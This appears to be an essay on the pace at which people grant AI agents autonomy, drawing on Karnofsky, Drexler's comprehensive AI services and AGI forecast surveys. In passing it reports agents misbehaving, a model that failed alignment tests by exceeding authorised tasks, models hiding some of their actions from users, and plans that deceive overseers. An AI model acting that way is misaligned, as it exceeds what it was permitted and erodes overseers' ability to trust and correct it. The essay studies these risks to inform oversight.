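A second difficulty, which he called the King Lear problem, may be even worse for a gradual process. Lear had to use his daughters' behavior while he held power to guess how they would treat him after he gave it up. Similarly, someone who extends an AI's autonomy step by step always has evidence from the previous step, when the AI had less power. That evidence is fairly good when the steps are small and similar, such as going from pricing socks to pricing coats, but it is poor for the step after which people could no longer take the power back.

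Karnofsky thought the details of this story were very unlikely to match the future, and he was assuming that people paid little attention to these problems. But the story shows that by 2023 he no longer thought a falling number of accidents was enough to make it clear that a system worked.

His view of the race changed too. After he joined Anthropic, 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. According to its summary, he rejected the idea that AI companies would all like to slow down and keep going only because the others do. Many don't want to slow down, he argued, since some don't believe in the risks and others may just be fine with them. In 2012 he had described a greedy programmer who breached conventional wisdom, but he now saw that kind of behaviour as normal in much of the industry, though he was talking about developing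 AI in general and not about dropping human review.

### How much people have handed over

The most detailed figures come from a study by Anthropic of what agents do through its API. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, a summary by a software vendor, gives the main results:

| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Actions by agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
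| Actions that appear to have a human in the loop in some way | 73% |
| Actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| Tool use that is for software engineering | nearly 50% |

These numbers rest on broad definitions, which can make the use of agents look more cautious than it is. An agent that can't delete files but does everything else without asking counts as having a safeguard, and it is still Agent AI. A person can also be in the loop "in some way" without approving each action, so 73 percent is probably well above the share of actions that somebody approved individually. The other 27 percent had no apparent human involvement, so agents are already a substantial part of this use.

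It also matters whether people were watching the irreversible actions, and we can't tell from the totals. The irreversible 0.8 percent could all have had a human in the loop, which would be close to what Karnofsky recommended, or they could all be among the 27 percent that did not.

A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. If each action has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a task with 100 actions has a 55 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to be concentrated in jobs such as customer service. But a low rate of irreversible actions becomes less reassuring as people give agents longer tasks.

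The large share of software engineering fits the pace inferred from Karnofsky very well. Darwin AI attributes this share to code being easy to test, review and reverse. Agents had begun to appear in health care, finance and cybersecurity, where mistakes do more harm, but were still little used there. However, people may use agents for code because the agents are more capable there, rather than because they have earned more trust. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. Fast tests would increase both capability and trust, so the shares alone can't show which one explains the pattern.

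Google's programmers also seem to work in the kind of team that Karnofsky expected. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Karnofsky had singled out AI research in 2011 when he spoke of understanding intelligence itself. If these people were mainly supplying ideas or corrections that the AI lacked, its autonomy was limited more by its capability than by how much people trusted it.

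Figures like these are easy to misread because they count different things. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to produce one code change, and a programmer approves only the finished change. The programmer has then approved 100 percent of the changes but only 2.5 percent of the actions. One company could truthfully say its programmers supervise everything, while another could call the same arrangement almost complete autonomy.

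Consumers have moved much faster than the gradual account suggests. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly one in forty, had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. These people haven't necessarily let the agent spend money, and some may never have given it a real task. But few can have spent that time comparing its proposals with the results, as Karnofsky's steps B and C require.

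### Whether trust came first

Under the rule Karnofsky proposed in 2012, people would need good evidence that agents worked before giving them more freedom. Some of the evidence from 2026 was unfavorable. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reported that by the middle of that month OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

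The 19 cases don't give us an error rate, because we don't know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble or how many failures nobody noticed. Publishing the cases also helps people judge the agents, which a gradual process needs. But the cases show that OpenAI had given agents enough freedom to misbehave before it was clear that they wouldn't. That is too early on a strict reading of Karnofsky's condition. A looser reading would allow it if failures do little damage and people respond by restoring the checks, since experiments have to be able to fail.

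OpenAI has held back at least one model because of bad test results. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised. Shelving the model looks like Karnofsky's step B, at considerable commercial cost, and is some evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety concerns.

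The case for trust is strongest in coding, where tests are fast, people can undo most mistakes, and programmers who use an agent every day see where it goes wrong. They can extend its freedom from small fixes to larger ones, much as the shop extended it from socks to coats. A commenter on West's 2023 post relied on the same sort of everyday experience when he argued that language models already showed a lot of common sense in following instructions. Another commenter gave a version of the Lance Armstrong objection, that a model may show its user only some of the actions it takes. This matters less for a bug fix, because a programmer can test the code without trusting the model's account of it.

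Outside coding, competition seems to explain more than trust does. In April 2023, somebody wrote in the same discussion that people were turning generative AI into agents "as fast as possible" because of the economic value. Nobody could have had a long record of agents working well by then. Trust in consumer agents should also grow slowly. A user who asks an agent to find the best insurance policy may not learn for years whether it chose well, and one household makes too few such decisions to build a record.

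Both explanations can apply to the same decision. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, links people's willingness to hand over control to how good the model is at the task, how risky the task is, competitive pressure and safety culture. It also covers how easily people can take control back. Their skills may decay while the AI does the work, and institutions may adapt to particular tools until it is hard to change them.

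That last question is a weak point in the gradual account. A shop can resume approving sock prices in an afternoon, but a company that dismissed its reviewers two years ago may no longer employ anyone who can do the job. Karnofsky's process is safe only if people can go back a step when something fails, and they are likely to lose that ability the longer an AI works well.

Setbacks would also be the best way to tell the two explanations apart. If people grant autonomy because of a good record, a serious failure should lead them to restore checks on that kind of work, even when competitors don't. If they grant it because of competition, it should lead them to fix the particular fault without reducing the agents' freedom. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra points towards the first explanation, but it is a limited example, because holding back a new model doesn't reduce the freedom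 of agents already in use.

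## Services first, general agents later

Karnofsky pictured a tool that people would gradually let do more by itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone needed such a general-purpose system. In the report that introduced comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, he argued that people would build many AI systems for particular jobs, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent general agent, these services would leave it little to do. He wrote the report between December 2016 and November 2018, before OpenAI published GPT-2.

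### How services would build more services

Drexler's simplest example of a service was translation. A superintelligent translator might draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but only to turn one text into another. It would have no reason to plan anything beyond the end of the document.

General intelligence would come from the process of making such services. Drexler reasoned that progress in AI would gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, although people still had to decide what the programs should search through. As more of the work became automatic, AI services would increasingly specify, build and test other services. Once they could do this for any job anyone wanted done, the collection would be as general as an AGI, even if no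 single service was. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS was effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

Drexler applied this to cancer research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task. In his version, one service might design molecules while another plans experiments, and doctors, patients and regulators review the proposals. If a company needs a service that predicts liver damage and none exists, its development services build one.

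Capability could therefore rise very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thought basic AI research needed little human intervention, because a new algorithm doesn't affect the outside world until somebody uses it. But he saw human guidance as part of the work in applications, because their purpose is to give people what they want. So we couldn't infer from fast progress in AI alone how fast people would stop supervising it.

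### Agents as products, and agents as rivals

Drexler's "AGI agent" is a much narrower category than Agent AI. He meant a single, fully general system that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world. A self-driving car is Agent AI because nobody approves each turn, but he called it a provider of services.

He made three separate claims about when people would hand over control, and they imply very different paces.

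He treated task-focused agents as ordinary products, which companies could sell as soon as they worked. This claim implies no particular order of development and no minimum level of intelligence. He also argued that such agents might spread quickly because they can pool what they learn. A car that drives 300 miles a day takes 27 years to cover three million miles, but a fleet of 10,000 covers that distance in a day, and the developer can then send the improved software to every car. A very large number of driving agents could therefore follow soon after the first good one, though this is an inference.

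His claim about order concerns superintelligence. He wrote that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could) precede" superintelligent agents, and that AGI agents would "follow rather than lead". "Will precede" is a forecast, but "readily could precede" would be true even if developers built the agent first, as long as they could have built the services first.

He expected competition to push people into letting machines make fast tactical decisions, but he thought people would keep strategic decisions for themselves, even if they had superintelligent advisers.

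### Late, but probably not never

Drexler gave two main reasons for expecting general agents to come late. They would be harder to build, because they seemed to need conceptual breakthroughs, while services could grow out of existing research step by step. Demand for them would also be lower. People want AI to drive a car, prove a theorem or disarm an opponent, and if services can do all of this, a general agent adds little. Drexler also argued that a system capable of improving itself would be useful for ordinary AI development before it became dangerous. He expected developers to use it that way, because they can test and combine separate components more easily than inspect one sealed system.

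He still thought somebody would build a general agent, because many people want to build AGI and services that can build any AI system can presumably build AGI too. He concluded that "it seems likely that AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented."

This concession tends to shorten the period in which people have superintelligent services but no superintelligent agent, because better services reduce the time and money needed to build the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the agent would take 500 people four years, or 2,000 years of work. If AI services do 99.9 percent of it, two years of human work remain, which ten people could finish in about ten weeks.

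The length of the period between AI services and general agents matters because Drexler wanted people to use it to prepare defences. He hoped that superintelligent advice and security services would already exist when the first dangerous agent appeared, and could help contain it. He did not say how long the period would last, but ten weeks would probably be too short for this and ten years might be enough.

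### What his critics expected

Despite what his conclusion might suggest, Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs "significantly before" any single superhuman AGI was developed, as he wrote in the version of his reply titled *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019). He thought deep learning might keep succeeding wherever there was plenty of data without learning to reason in general ways. For example, it could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. Replacing people in most professions would take time, so he probably had years in mind rather than weeks.

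Ngo expected this period to end for reasons of efficiency. People use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services also needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that could learn new jobs quickly. His overall objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He expected companies to merge their services into one system as they removed people from the process, and perhaps to tell it to maximise shareholder value. By his account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

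Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of Drexler's report, also expected services to come first, because systems that people assemble from separate parts tend to work sooner and with less computing power. But he thought a single system that learns a whole task at once would do better once it had enough data and computing power, as had already happened in image recognition. Two years later he described this as a moving frontier, with assembled systems handling the most complex tasks at any given time and single systems taking over the simpler ones. On this view, services would give way to agents at different times for different tasks.

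Shah had also considered whether people would build AI that pursues goals at all, in the post immediately before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019), dated 7 January. He thought they would be inclined to, since they want AI to help them achieve their own goals. But the AI doesn't need to have the long-term goal by itself, as long as the person and the AI together have it. Someone could give the AI a task each morning, and the AI could plan and act for that day only. It would be Agent AI and could be very powerful, but it would not be the kind of agent that Drexler expected to come late.

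Shah also argued that training an AI chief executive by ordinary reinforcement learning would require many complete attempts at the job. If one attempt lasts five years and training takes a thousand of them, the developers need a thousand companies willing to let an AI that is still learning run them for five years. This practical obstacle would delay long-term agents even if everybody wanted them, though he allowed that another method might avoid it.

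One reader of Shah's summary asked why nobody would connect the services to make an agent as soon as the services existed. The agent would then arrive almost at the same time as the services, leaving no time to prepare defences. Shah answered with an example in which one service thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Together they can take on long tasks, but neither pursues a long-term goal. The reader replied that the plan itself could still involve deceiving people. Shah conceded this, but thought the problem would be easier to deal with in a plan, because people could inspect it.

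This exchange closely resembles the one between Karnofsky and Tallinn. The plan is what Karnofsky wanted the computer to print, and the second service is more or less Tallinn's master program. The time between having services and having something that behaves like an agent is then the time it takes somebody to connect the plan to the second service.

The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to Drexler but unsure about the same point. *Book Review* (Alexander 2019) described a possible future with a vast ecosystem of superintelligent services before any superintelligent agents. Alexander thought current methods would produce an AI that studied past attempts to obtain paperclips and gave a person a plan for making them 10 percent more effectively. Since an agent could do better, he expected pressure to build one "eventually", and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

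Alexander also described how agents could come before services. Developers might train a general reasoner by letting it act in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, and this might produce agents more easily than services. He also wondered whether systems that choose what to read and whom to ask would eventually outperform systems that don't. By 2025, they had begun to do so on hard problems, which supports his doubt, although a system can make such choices in a sealed environment and still only give advice.

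| Writer | What ends the services-only period | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | somebody uses the services to build a general agent | no figure, but he hoped for time to prepare defences |
| Ngo | companies merge services and remove people to save effort | probably years, by inference |
| Shah | single systems get enough data and computing power | different for every task |
| Alexander | agents are more effective | until "eventually", if services do come first |

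### One model for many jobs

Alexander explained Drexler's idea by saying that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. He saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go. Nine months later OpenAI published GPT-3, and from then on a single model could translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation.

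Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and he acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He still thought the report's abstract model fitted well. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with extra training and prompts, and he argued that general ability makes such specialisation easier.

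He was right that a general model can have a narrow job. A hospital can use the same model to summarise notes and answer patients' questions, and neither use requires broad goals. He could also point out that these models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, which fitted his view that a system can become very capable without striving for anything.

But the review also weakened his reasons for expecting a delay. Drexler wrote that general agents now seemed possible to reach more directly than he had thought. He also found that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He still believed services made general agents less valuable, but he thought people were likely to develop the agents anyway.

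These concessions affect the pace more than his conclusion that the model still fitted. In 2019, the difficulty of building a general agent would have caused a delay even if many people had wanted one. Once a single model has most of the abilities, a developer can start with a loop like Hulbert's 24-line script instead of finding and combining hundreds of services. The remaining reason for delay is a lack of demand, but people ran AutoGPT around the clock in 2023, which suggests that at least some demand existed before such systems were any good.

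General models also make one of Drexler's safety measures harder to apply. He wanted different systems to propose plans, criticise them and test them, because independent systems can catch one another's mistakes. If the proposer and the critic are copies of one model, they may miss the same mistakes. Developers can reduce this problem by training or prompting the copies differently, but it is hard to know how much independence this adds.

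The 2023 review skipped chapters 26 to 37 of the original report. These include the chapters where he said that services would or could precede agents and that people would keep strategic control. So although the review updates several of his reasons, it doesn't show whether he still held either conclusion.

### Drexler's view of agents in 2025 and 2026

Drexler kept developing the idea in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. By June 2025, when he published *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), companies were selling many systems they called agentic. He saw specialisation in these systems because one model would direct others with narrower jobs, and he wrote that even being a generalist was becoming "a specialized role".

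In November 2025, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argued that people's intuitions about intelligence come from living things, which evolution shaped. The blog post *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to Drexler's perspective. This helps explain why the spread of products called agents did not change his mind. He was asking whether AI systems had lasting goals of their own, not whether they acted without permission.

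His fullest recent statement is *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which mentions Claude Opus 4.5 and so dates from November 2025 or later. He wrote that systems with many components had become dominant, and that agentic workflows organised work on particular tasks "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". He thought developments fitted the logic of his framework. For large projects, he recommended that several AI systems propose competing plans and that people choose among them with AI advice. Specialised systems would carry out limited tasks while others monitored the results.

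In January 2026, Jack Clark also praised Drexler in an entry of his newsletter Import AI, *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), for seeing before ChatGPT that people's first contact with truly powerful AI would involve many interacting services, not one inscrutable independent agent. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells both models and agents.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, however, makes weaker claims about timing than Drexler's 2019 report did. He wrote that unified agents "may be developed", that ambitious projects don't require them, and that he didn't know which possibilities would become real, or when. He called his work conditional analysis, not prediction. The argument that people *could* get the benefits of superintelligence without general agents may well be right, but we can't infer from it how long they will choose to do so.

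### Ten thousand agents and one problem

In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They proved that, in the equations that describe fluids, a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. A computer checked the proof.

This was Agent AI, judged by who acts. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. Even at one step a minute each, they would have taken 52.8 million steps, far too many for people to approve individually.

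It looks more like a service by Drexler's test. The agents had one clearly stated problem, stopped after a few days, and delivered something that others could check without trusting them. Drexler had described the appeal of checkable output in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he wrote "the proof checks or it doesn't" about software that comes with a proof of its correctness.

We can't infer from the number of agents how specialised they were. OpenAI could have given different instructions to copies of one general model, much as a firm can hire a thousand graduates of the same course and give each a different job. If it did, which seems likely, the team resembled CAIS in how it divided the work but not in how OpenAI developed the agents. It would also fit Shah's moving frontier, with a structured team taking on a problem too hard for a single system.

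It is also unclear how much of the strategy came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied seeing that work. In Buckmaster's account, people supplied the central approach and the agents carried it out. But if OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the approach themselves, which would make them considerably more general than a service that fills in the steps of someone else's plan.

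A more basic problem is that nearly anything can count as a service. Ngo worried in 2019 that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy idea of AGI with a fuzzy idea of a service, one that made sense for the AI of the time but might not for much more powerful systems. Drexler himself wrote that there was no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. If a team that can solve a famous open problem by itself is a service because its task has an end, very few commercial products could be evidence against his model.

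A stricter test is whether the system chooses its own next job and keeps pursuing a goal after the current job is finished. The mathematics team apparently did neither. But if a company told the same 10,000 agents to make as much money as possible, with no end date, it would have something close to the money-maximisers that Drexler described in 2019 as a possible or even likely thing for people to build. The company could keep the same model and change only the instruction and the agents' access to bank accounts and markets. The agents might be bad at it, because running a business gives slower and less clear feedback than a proof checker does. Even so, turning a service into a general agent would then depend mainly on the agents' competence at long, open-ended work, and hardly at all on engineering.

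### What would refute the order

AutoGPT, Claude Code and Meta's Muse all arrived before anyone had comprehensive superintelligent services. They don't refute Drexler, because he predicted that superintelligent services would come before superintelligent agents. Weaker agents aren't evidence against that prediction, however many there are, but a superintelligent agent would be if it arrived while services were still below that level.

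We could still learn something about the size of the gap from the slower cars. If cars and trains had used the same engine for years and become faster together, we would have little reason to expect trains to be decades ahead of cars in reaching 500. AI advisers and AI agents have used the same underlying models since GPT-3, and since late 2024 companies have often released a new model on the same day as an agent that uses it. This suggests that superintelligent services and superintelligent agents might also arrive close together.

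Drexler's order also has some support from mathematics, where a superhuman service has come before a superhuman general agent. By late 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that the best human experts had not solved, but nobody had shown a general agent that was similarly superior at running a company or a government department. A system can answer a limited question superbly and still fail at a project that takes months, because it has many more chances to go wrong.

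A clear refutation would be a single system that pursued broad goals over long periods and outdid experts in most fields before people had superhuman services for many ordinary jobs, such as diagnosing diseases or designing bridges. But this might be hard to observe, because if the agent could do those jobs, its owner could sell them as services on the day it was finished, and the agent and the services would arrive together.

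A tie like that would not refute the weaker half of Drexler's claim, "readily could", since people might still have been able to build the services first. To refute it, we would need to find that no practical method produced superintelligent advice without also producing a system with broad goals of its own. But for anyone counting on the services to help prepare for the agent, a tie would be almost as bad as the agent coming first.

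### Who chooses the strategy

Drexler's claim about strategic control doesn't depend on which system arrives first. He accepted that speed would push people out of tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. But he thought it would not push them out of strategic decisions, where good judgement matters more than speed. If a board takes two days to choose a two-year plan, the delay is about 0.3 percent of the plan's length. He also argued that an AI able to make an excellent decision could equally well offer people a set of excellent options.

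This gives the ceiling a basis other than the cost of a reviewer. A reviewer is worth paying only if she catches enough errors, but a strategic decision also expresses what the decision maker wants. If a town must choose between a cheaper hospital and a nearer one, a lower error rate won't settle the choice. Drexler added that senior decision makers would want to keep their authority, and would probably do so "unless forcibly dislodged".

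The chief executive in Ngo's example is a harder case, because a company employs her for her judgement. If she can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the owners could dismiss her and keep the final authority themselves. Ngo would then be right about managers and Drexler about owners. But if the owners tell the AI to maximise the value of their shares, they have made one strategic decision and left all later ones to the AI.

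People can also keep the final choice while losing most of their influence over it. Drexler wrote that a leader in a hurry could scan a menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice". If an AI considers 10,000 plans and shows her five, it has already rejected 9,995. He also allowed for people to approve, in advance, strategies that give the AI great flexibility in an emergency. His ceiling could therefore formally hold even if people decided very little.

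### The Maven system in the Iran war

The United States military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them all could not have checked them properly. If 50 officers had been on duty at all times and shared the approvals, each target could have had 72 minutes of one officer's attention. Officers may also have examined some targets long before the war. So the rate shows how much pressure human review could have been under, but it doesn't measure how careful the review was.

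One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir disputed that its software was responsible. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reported the company's position that there was no evidence of a fault in the software.

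Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

If a person approved every strike, Maven was Tool AI, even at that speed. But a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on the software, so Amodei's statement and the officials' criticism could both be true. The extreme case of such reliance is Armstrong's indirect agent, a tool whose advice people always follow.

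The case also blurs Drexler's line between tactics and strategy. A defender has only seconds to respond to an approaching missile, but a strike on a building can wait a day. Much of the hurry in striking fixed targets comes from a strategic decision to hit many of them quickly. Commanders can therefore keep control of the strategy, as Drexler expected, yet choose one that leaves their staff too little time to think about each strike.

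None of these accounts suggests that software decided to start the war or set its aims. This is only weak support for Drexler's ceiling, because nobody has shown that the leaders had an AI whose strategy they could not improve on. The real test will come if such a system exists and some governments or companies let it choose their strategy. If those governments or companies then defeat rivals whose leaders still choose for themselves, the rival leaders will have the competitive reason to give up control that Drexler thought they would lack.

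## Turning the implied lags into calendar dates

To get a date from a lag, we need to know when the lag begins. Hardly any of the writers specified this, and their texts support two answers that are decades apart.

The lag can be counted from two starting points. If the arguments are about AGI, it begins when somebody builds an AGI, so the agents these writers had in mind can arrive only then or later. We can call this the AGI clock. On the other reading, the task clock, the same pressures act on each capability as soon as software has it, so translation and route planning have separate starting dates. For the many jobs that language models can do, the date is around 2020, when GPT-3 made such models useful.

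Suppose a hotel owner wrote in 2012 that hotels would let robots work unsupervised one year after the robots were good enough. If she meant good enough to run a whole hotel, and robots reach that level in 2050, her date is 2051. If she meant good enough to do each job separately, and robots become able to vacuum corridors in 2018 and cook breakfast in 2035, the same one-year lag gives 2019 and 2036.

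### Which clock the texts support

Karnofsky wrote about a "tool-AGI", and about people who might race to build an "agent-AGI". If we take these words literally, his claim runs on the AGI clock, and what people do with weaker software can't confirm or refute it. But his evidence came from "practically all software developed to date", and he observed that software kept becoming better than people at answering questions "in surprising new domains". If his claim applies to each domain once software becomes better than people there, it runs on the task clock.

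Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* also mixes AGI with narrower systems. He described the proposal as one for "smarter-than-human planning Oracles", but his counterexamples were cars, factory robots and trading programs. He added that AI programmers were generally keener to build self-driving cars than to "just" do Google Maps. A self-driving car doesn't need AGI, so for driving, at least, he already saw people working towards agents in 2012.

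Gwern leans further towards the task clock. Although he disputed Karnofsky's view of what "future AGIs" would resemble, he called Tool AI "just an extrapolation of current systems", and his main examples were trading, chess and drones. He later added YouTube, which had switched from a program that predicted the next video a viewer would watch to one trained by reinforcement learning. His economic argument also has no threshold at which the pressure begins. He wrote that "as the AI gets better, the gain from replacing the human increases greatly."

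Both clocks apply to Drexler because he made separate claims. His forecast about order concerns "SI-level" (superintelligent) AI agents, so its clock starts even later than AGI. But he also expected competition to push people to let AI control decisions wherever it decides better than they do, counting speed as part of "better". That can happen one kind of decision at a time. His preface describes current AI as a growing set of capabilities in which agency is "optional", which suggests that people could already choose agents for some jobs.

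Tallinn's master program depended on an extremely good predictor, so the AGI clock is the best measure of the lag he implied. In the version of his conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, he spoke of an "unknown gap" before anyone might need tools for making AGI safer.

### When people expected AGI

In 2012, Karnofsky attributed an estimate of 20 to 100 years to the Singularity Institute, which gives a range from 2032 to 2112. He did not present it as his own forecast, and he gave no probabilities. The range is 80 years wide, so a lag of a few weeks or even a few years changes it little.

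Expert surveys provide more evidence. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked 549 people when there would be a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

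The 2040 figure depends a lot on who answered. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. He suspected that experts who didn't work on AGI would be more cautious. The survey gives some support for this, since the median was 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for the leading experts. The mean across all respondents was 2081 because some gave very late dates. Seven said the chance would never reach 50 percent.

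For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a larger group in May and June 2016, the year of Gwern's essay. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. Their standard was stricter because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 percent chance within 45 years (by 2061).

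The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues instead asked some of the researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They considered this a logically similar question, but the 50 percent date moved to 122 years away, or 2138. The 77-year difference is longer than any lag we can reasonably infer from the tool and agent debate. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected the original milestone in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

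By the time Drexler published his report, 2060 was a fairly standard expert estimate for the arrival of human-level machine intelligence. Respondents to a late 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by then.

These dates are probably too early for the AI that Karnofsky described. He defined AGI as vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which is far more than matching a typical worker in most professions. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of reaching the human level. The median answers were 10 percent and 75 percent. If Karnofsky's lag starts only after this further step, his dates could be decades later.

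Dates counted from the arrival of AGI are also open to doubt because, as Müller and Bostrom noted, predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made. If forecasters keep postponing AGI, an argument that predicts a change two weeks after it arrives could go untested for a very long time.

### Starting from language models

The task clock could reasonably start on 11 June 2020, when OpenAI announced the GPT-3 API for programmers, or on 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT to the public.

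Nobody writing in 2012 or 2016 could have named these dates, because we know they are important only from what happened afterwards. From 2017, when Grace and colleagues published their survey results, somebody using the task clock didn't need to name them, because the survey also covered particular skills. The researchers surveyed expected AI to be better than people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and working as a surgeon by 2053.

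Adding a lag of up to 44 months (the longest wait in the illustration about dropping reviewers) to those forecasts puts unsupervised trucks between 2027 and 2031 and unsupervised surgical machines between 2053 and 2057. A reader in 2017 could therefore have expected agents to arrive gradually over several decades, starting well before AGI, without foreseeing language models.

The table below adds each argument's implied lag to both clocks. For the arguments from 2011 and 2012, the AGI clock uses the Singularity Institute's range and Müller and Bostrom's medians. For the later ones, it uses Grace and colleagues' dates. The dates in brackets start from the year by which the experts gave AGI a 10 percent chance.

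| Argument | Inferred lag | AGI clock, institute's range | AGI clock, expert survey | Task clock from GPT-3 | Task clock from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody adds an action loop (2011) | days or weeks | 2032 to 2112 | 2040 (2022) | June or July 2020 | December 2022 |
| People drop checks after good results (2012) | 3 days to 2 years | 2032 to 2114 | 2040 to 2042 (2022 to 2024) | June 2020 to June 2022 | December 2022 to December 2024 |
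| Reviewers cost more than they save (2016) | 0 to 44 months | not used | 2061 to 2065 (2025 to 2029) | June 2020 to February 2024 | November 2022 to July 2026 |
| Acting improves the answers (2016) | about zero | not used | 2061 (2025) | June 2020 | November 2022 |
| Services come before general agents (2019) | 10 weeks to 10 years after superintelligent services | not used | 2063 to 2101 (2027 to 2065) | no date | no date |

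All the lags are inferences, and several depend on invented figures from the earlier illustrations. The two years for dropping checks cover approving loans but not choosing new products. The ten weeks and ten years for Drexler are also illustrations. His row includes a further 2 to 30 years for AI to go from human level to superintelligence, in line with the periods that Müller and Bostrom asked about. The row has no date on the task clock because language models were too far from comprehensive superintelligent services to start that clock.

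For the first four arguments, changing the forecast of when AI will be good enough moves the central date by at least 17 years, while the longest lag is under four years. So two readers could agree about how people will behave once AI is good enough and still disagree by 17 years or more about when agents will arrive.

The date ranges also show that tying agents to the arrival of AGI did not rule out early agents. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a one in ten chance that AGI would exist by 2022, and the action loop would have followed almost at once. Someone who accepted that estimate would have been only mildly surprised by agents in 2023.

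The dates on the task clock are often too early, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT could not yet do most of the jobs in question. Under the illustrative rule for dropping reviewers, agents became reliable enough for one-hour tasks with cheap errors in early 2025. The 44-month lag should start then, which puts one-hour tasks with very expensive errors near the end of 2028, not in July 2026. Similarly, a bank that wants two years of results before it lets an agent approve loans has to count from the start of its own trial, not from the release of ChatGPT. The single starting date in each column is therefore a simplification, since the right date differs from job to job.

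### Carlsmith's deadline of 2070

Numbers are rare in this debate, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put probabilities on several of the relevant claims. He asked whether it would become possible and affordable by 2070 to build what he called APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
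- Agentic planning: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
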